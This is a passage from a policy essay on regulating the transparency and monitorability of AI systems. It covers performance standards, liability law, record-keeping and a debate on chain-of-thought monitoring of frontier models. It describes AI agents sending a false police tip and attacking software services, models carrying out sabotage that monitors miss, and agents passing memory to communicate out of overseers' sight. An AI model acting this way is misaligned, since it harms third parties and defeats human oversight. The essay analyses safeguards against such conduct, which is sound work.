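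The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* argues against design standards for machine learning because systems vary too much and regulators will almost certainly never have the capacity to tell companies exactly how to design, train and use them. Performance standards leave the method to the company. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, considers well-written performance standards often more effective and efficient than design standards, but notes that few real regulations are purely one type or the other.

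A performance standard works only if someone can measure the performance. An examiner can count the errors that caseworkers catch in a benefits office, but it is much harder to measure how well a developer would detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and favors management-based regulation, which, like a leash, can move with what it restrains. Someone still has to oversee this kind of regulation, and in Canada's employment insurance case, the department assessed itself.

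Lawmakers could also start with broad principles and move towards specific rules over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach for frontier models, beginning with principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators and outside reviewers would closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and more specific rules would follow as regulators gained expertise. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking.

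Schuett and colleagues list several assumptions behind this advice. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but don't have the same incentives as the public. They also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They accept that anyone who disagrees with these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

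Two years later, the assumption about incentives looks sound, since OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety bars. But close oversight of monitorability has barely begun. California and the EU's code of practice still let each developer write its own criteria, and principles without oversight leave developers to set the transparency level, as they did before.

### When reviewers make the difference

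Another invented example shows what a regulator would need to know to set the level case by case. Of 10,000 benefits decisions, an opaque system gets 500 wrong and a transparent one gets 800 wrong. Caseworkers catch 10 percent of the opaque system's errors, which leaves 450. If they catch a share c of the transparent system's errors, it leaves fewer only if

800 × (1 − c) < 450, so c > 0.4375

or about 44 percent. An agency whose caseworkers catch 60 percent would be left with 320 errors, so it should use the transparent system. If another agency gives its caseworkers two minutes per file and they catch only 25 percent, it would be left with 600 errors and should use the opaque one. Making both agencies use the same system would harm claimants at one of them.

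Higher stakes make both systems' errors worse in the same proportion, so they affect this comparison only because careful review costs money. Suppose that catching 60 percent of the transparent system's errors requires an extra $5 of staff time per decision, or $50,000 in all. The agency would avoid 130 errors (450 − 320), so the review is worth the money only if an average error does more than about $385 of harm. Wrongly stopping a family's rent support probably does that much harm, but wrongly delaying a $20 refund doesn't.

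Setting the minimum case by case works better than fixing a single level if whoever sets it has accurate figures, but usually only the deployer has them. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser describe the same problem with regulation in general. An efficient rule would take account of each company's compliance costs, but often only the company knows them.

A deployer can exploit this by overstating how many errors its staff catch. An agency that wants to cut its review staff might claim that c is 60 percent when it is 25. The regulator would approve the transparent system, expecting 320 errors to remain, but 600 would remain. An agency that prefers the opaque system could instead claim that its staff catch 50 percent of that system's errors. Only 250 would then seem to remain, and c would have to exceed about 69 percent for the transparent system to do better.

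A fixed minimum that required the transparent system would make the second agency's claim irrelevant but would not affect the first agency's. To see how much misreporting would make a fixed minimum the better policy, suppose that ten agencies each make 10,000 decisions, and that c is 60 percent at eight of them and 25 percent at the other two.

| Policy | Errors left at all ten agencies |
|---|---|
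| All ten use the opaque system | 4,500 |
| A fixed minimum makes all ten use the transparent system | 3,760 |
| Each uses whichever system leaves it with fewer errors | 3,460 |
| The same, but two of the eight misreport and use the opaque system | 3,720 |
| The same, but three of the eight misreport and use the opaque system | 3,850 |

When agencies report accurate figures, setting the minimum case by case leaves 300 fewer errors than fixing it. Each agency that misreports undetected adds 130 errors, so three such agencies are enough to make the fixed minimum better. More would be needed if the eight were less careful reviewers or the opaque system were more accurate. A regulator choosing between the two policies needs to estimate how often deployers would mislead it, as well as how accurate the systems are.

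### Architecture rules and outcome rules for frontier models

In 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research debated a similar choice for frontier models on *evhub's Shortform*, Hubinger's thread on the forum LessWrong. Both had contributed to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which recommended monitoring chains of thought, but they disagreed about what developers should promise.

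Hubinger proposed a rule based on outcomes, under which companies would test whether auditing or monitoring would catch a model carrying out sophisticated sabotage. He argued that developers' safety reports rely above all on the claim that it would, and that this claim currently depends heavily on readable chains of thought. In his view, latent reasoning is bad almost entirely because it could make such sabotage harder to catch, and so is training that rewards or punishes what a model writes in its chain of thought.

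Under Hubinger's proposal, a company would use a model internally only if the model could not complete difficult sabotage tasks in a test without a monitor catching it. The testers would first have to try seriously to bring out the model's full abilities. The monitor could use any method the company uses in practice, including tools for interpreting the model's internals. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement from the companies rather than a full ban.

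People who disagree about architecture could still accept this rule. A developer that believes it can understand latent reasoning would have a chance to prove it. A company whose model failed could improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. The requirement would also become more demanding as models improved, because the monitor would have to keep up.

Balesni tentatively preferred this to having no commitment, but saw two main problems with it. The first was that staff would argue over the test results after much work had gone into the model, when the company had strong reasons to use it. They could dispute whether the testers had tried hard enough, or whether the results applied to real use. Retraining the model with a different architecture would be extremely expensive, so Balesni expected companies to settle for partial fixes, such as a little extra training.

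Balesni's other objection was that tests measure only a few kinds of behaviour that people already know to look for, while a chain of thought can reveal something nobody was testing for. A model could therefore pass every test even though its overseers had lost a way to notice problems they hadn't anticipated. He also mentioned an argument that latent reasoning might make the worst kinds of misaligned behaviour more likely, which a test of monitoring wouldn't address. He favoured an agreement not to train models that reason this way, possibly combined with Hubinger's rule.

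Hubinger replied that it would be easier to keep a new architecture out of the next model once there was clear evidence that it had made the current model harder to monitor. Balesni agreed that evidence would help, but thought it might arrive too late. A new architecture might have little effect at first but still make unwritten reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next.

Suppose a model can solve six-minute problems without writing anything down, whichever of two designs the developer uses. That time doubles each generation with the old design and triples with the new one. A test of the first generation would find no difference. The second generation would reach 12 minutes with the old design and 18 with the new one, a gap that might look like chance. The third would reach 24 and 54, but by then the developer might have built its research around the new design.

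GPT-6 Astra gives some support to both architecture rules and outcome rules. Pachocki said its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so an architecture rule that capped depth at twice GPT-4's would have allowed it, even though OpenAI found a substantial drop in monitorability. An outcome rule might have caught the drop, but OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to shelve a finished model that looked better behaved than its predecessor. Balesni expects companies to get that kind of decision wrong.

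Either rule would also be hard to write. Participants in the thread pointed out that "neuralese" is too vague a term to enforce consistently, but that lawyers could mathematically define architectures with unlimited serial depth. Such a definition could use Redwood Research's method for calculating opaque serial depth. However, Redwood Research warns in its proposal for tracking architectures that AI agents might pass one another parts of their internal memory, which could allow hidden communication while adding little depth.

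Balesni also suggested a version of the outcome rule without a pass mark. Companies would publish how monitorable their internal models were, and an outside organisation would check their methods and see the full results. Companies would have less reason to game the tests if no score could block a model, and they could include tests too rough to serve as a pass mark. Tomek Korbak said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that most policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs, but he saw no significant drawbacks to developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions about training and deployment.

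### Whether greater capability can justify less scrutiny

In November 2026, O'Keefe and Winter rejected any gain in AI capability that makes AI harder to scrutinise. The incidents that prompted their article include a false tip that an Anthropic agent sent to a real police department. Outside researchers also discovered that, months earlier, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for software developers.

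Their argument is about accountability, so it doesn't depend on whether a less monitorable model causes less harm on average. To decide who was at fault for the police tip, an investigator would need to know whether the agent believed it was in a test, misunderstood its instructions or knew that the tip was false. Its actions might look the same in all three cases.

Taken literally, the principle would forbid any model that was harder to scrutinise than its predecessor, as Astra was. This would treat companies unequally, because a company whose last model was easy to monitor would face a stricter limit than one whose last model was nearly opaque. Setting the same minimum for every company would avoid this, but people would have to agree on a number, and nobody has proposed one in any detail.

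A common objection to such a minimum is that it could lock in current technology. A law that required long reasoning to pass through text would still require it after researchers had found a better way to follow a model's internal numbers. To avoid this, lawmakers could give the rule an expiry date or, as the AI Act does with its technical standards, accept any other method that a developer showed to be equally good. Waiting is also risky if, as Balesni worries, companies become committed to opaque designs before anyone regulates them.

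A minimum can also deprive people of benefits. If the opaque system in the earlier example made 100 errors instead of 500, staff would have to catch almost 89 percent of the transparent system's 800 errors for the transparent system to do better, which few reviewers could manage. If the systems were diagnosing tumours, requiring the transparent one would probably leave more patients misdiagnosed. This objection is strongest where mistakes are soon discovered, and weaker for fraud scores or agents' hidden intentions.

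The objection about rivals is that careful companies would follow the rule and lose customers to less careful ones. This is less of a problem if a country regulates which systems companies may sell or use there, because foreign developers have to comply too. But a country can't regulate training and internal use by a company that does both abroad. A rule limited to sales, though, would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using them internally.

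### Making companies pay for harm

The law can also leave the transparency level to the company and hold it liable when its system hurts someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive.

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. An opaque model can make a defect, or its role in the injury, almost impossible for her to prove, so the directive gives her some help:

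- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, and can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If she still faces excessive difficulty, particularly because of technical complexity, she may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes it.

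The company can rebut these presumptions, but to do so it may need to show how its system reached the output that hurt her. The court has to protect trade secrets during the case, though secrecy doesn't automatically excuse the company from disclosure.

This could change what a company gains from opacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that people blame a home medical device for 100 injuries, that a defect caused 40 of them, and that each successful claim costs the maker €50,000. Under the old rules, perhaps only 20 people could have proved their claims against an opaque device, so the maker would have paid €1 million. If courts now presume in 70 cases that the device was defective and caused the injury, and the maker can't rebut any of them, it pays €3.5 million. With readable records, it could show what happened in each case and pay only the 40 genuine claims, which come to €2 million.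 It would then have a reason to spend up to €1.5 million on making the device transparent.

Courts haven't yet applied the presumptions, so nobody knows how strong the incentive will be. The directive also won't help most of the people discussed here. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone wrongly refused a loan or benefits can't use it. Neither can a company such as Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in a wider range of cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

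A manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. An opaque model might make this defence easier to argue. Liability also applies only after someone has been hurt and has connected the injury to the system. If an AI agent caused a disaster that cost more than its developer was worth, the threat of liability would have given the developer too little incentive to prevent it.

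Disclosing an incident helps only if there is evidence of what happened. American state laws require developers to report safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that they don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could report on time that an agent had broken into another company's system, yet have no record of the agent's reasoning.

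### A low minimum with higher levels above it

A duty to keep such records would be a sensible low minimum for every system that makes decisions about people or acts on its own. For a language-model agent, the records could include its full chain of thought, its actions, the version of the model and any setting that changes how much it reasons without writing. Storing text is cheap compared with training or running a model, and the duty wouldn't rule out any architecture. But the records wouldn't include reasoning that the model never wrote. They would also contain private information about claimants or patients, so the law would have to limit who could read them and how long the company could keep them.

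The AI Act's postponed duties already include a version of this minimum. High-risk systems will have to log events automatically, and developers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But a log that shows an agent opened a file and refused a claim may not show why.

Governments could then add requirements for particular uses, as in this illustration:

| Use | Added requirement | Who could check |
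|---|---|---|
| Refusing credit or stopping benefits | True reasons for each decision | A regulator that changes the stated reason in sample files and reruns them |
| Choosing whom to investigate | Staff catch a set share of the system's errors | An outside examiner who plants errors in ordinary files |
| Diagnosis that doctors can soon confirm | Either a reviewable basis for the advice or published evidence of accuracy | A medical regulator |
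| Internal use of frontier models | Outside review of designs that allow more hidden reasoning, plus tests of monitoring | A government institute or an independent evaluator |

The categories should depend on facts that an outsider can easily confirm, such as whether software can stop a payment. If they depend on a matter of opinion, such as whether the software has "little to no impact" on people, a department can argue for the answer it prefers. Fact-based categories will sometimes put a harmless system in a strict category, but they leave less room for the misreporting that can make case-by-case setting worse than a fixed minimum.

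Reviewers differ, so some variation would remain within each category. An outside examiner could measure c without relying on the deployer's word. Suppose the examiner adds 100 files with planted errors to an agency's ordinary files, and its caseworkers catch 60. The true rate is then probably between 50 and 70 percent, which is above the 44 percent in the example. With only 25 planted errors, catching 15 would also be 60 percent, but the range would be about 41 to 79 percent, so the examiner couldn't rule out a rate below 44 percent. A test of 100 files is a small burden for an agency that handles 10,000. The caseworkers shouldn't know which files are part of the test, and someone has to correct those files before they affect a real claimant.

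Examining every small deployer this way would be too expensive. A regulator could test a random sample and let the others use a simple default, such as an interpretable model for choosing whom to investigate. An agency that wanted to use an opaque system would have to pay for a test and pass it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the information.

Frontier models have few enough developers that experts could examine each one closely. Opaque serial depth could trigger this review instead of serving as a strict limit. Redwood Research suggests that outside experts might review a model whenever a new technique gives it significantly more depth. It also proposes comparing how quickly models' unwritten reasoning improves with how quickly their overall abilities improve. If a new design made unwritten reasoning improve unusually fast compared with the past trend, reviewers might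 notice the change that Balesni fears before several generations had passed.

The reviewers would need enough independence to recommend rejecting a design. An evaluator that depends on the developer for access and future work may hesitate to do so, while a government institute may lack the legal power to demand the evidence. Timing matters as much as access, because reviewers who first see a design after training face the same pressure to approve the model that Balesni expects inside the company.
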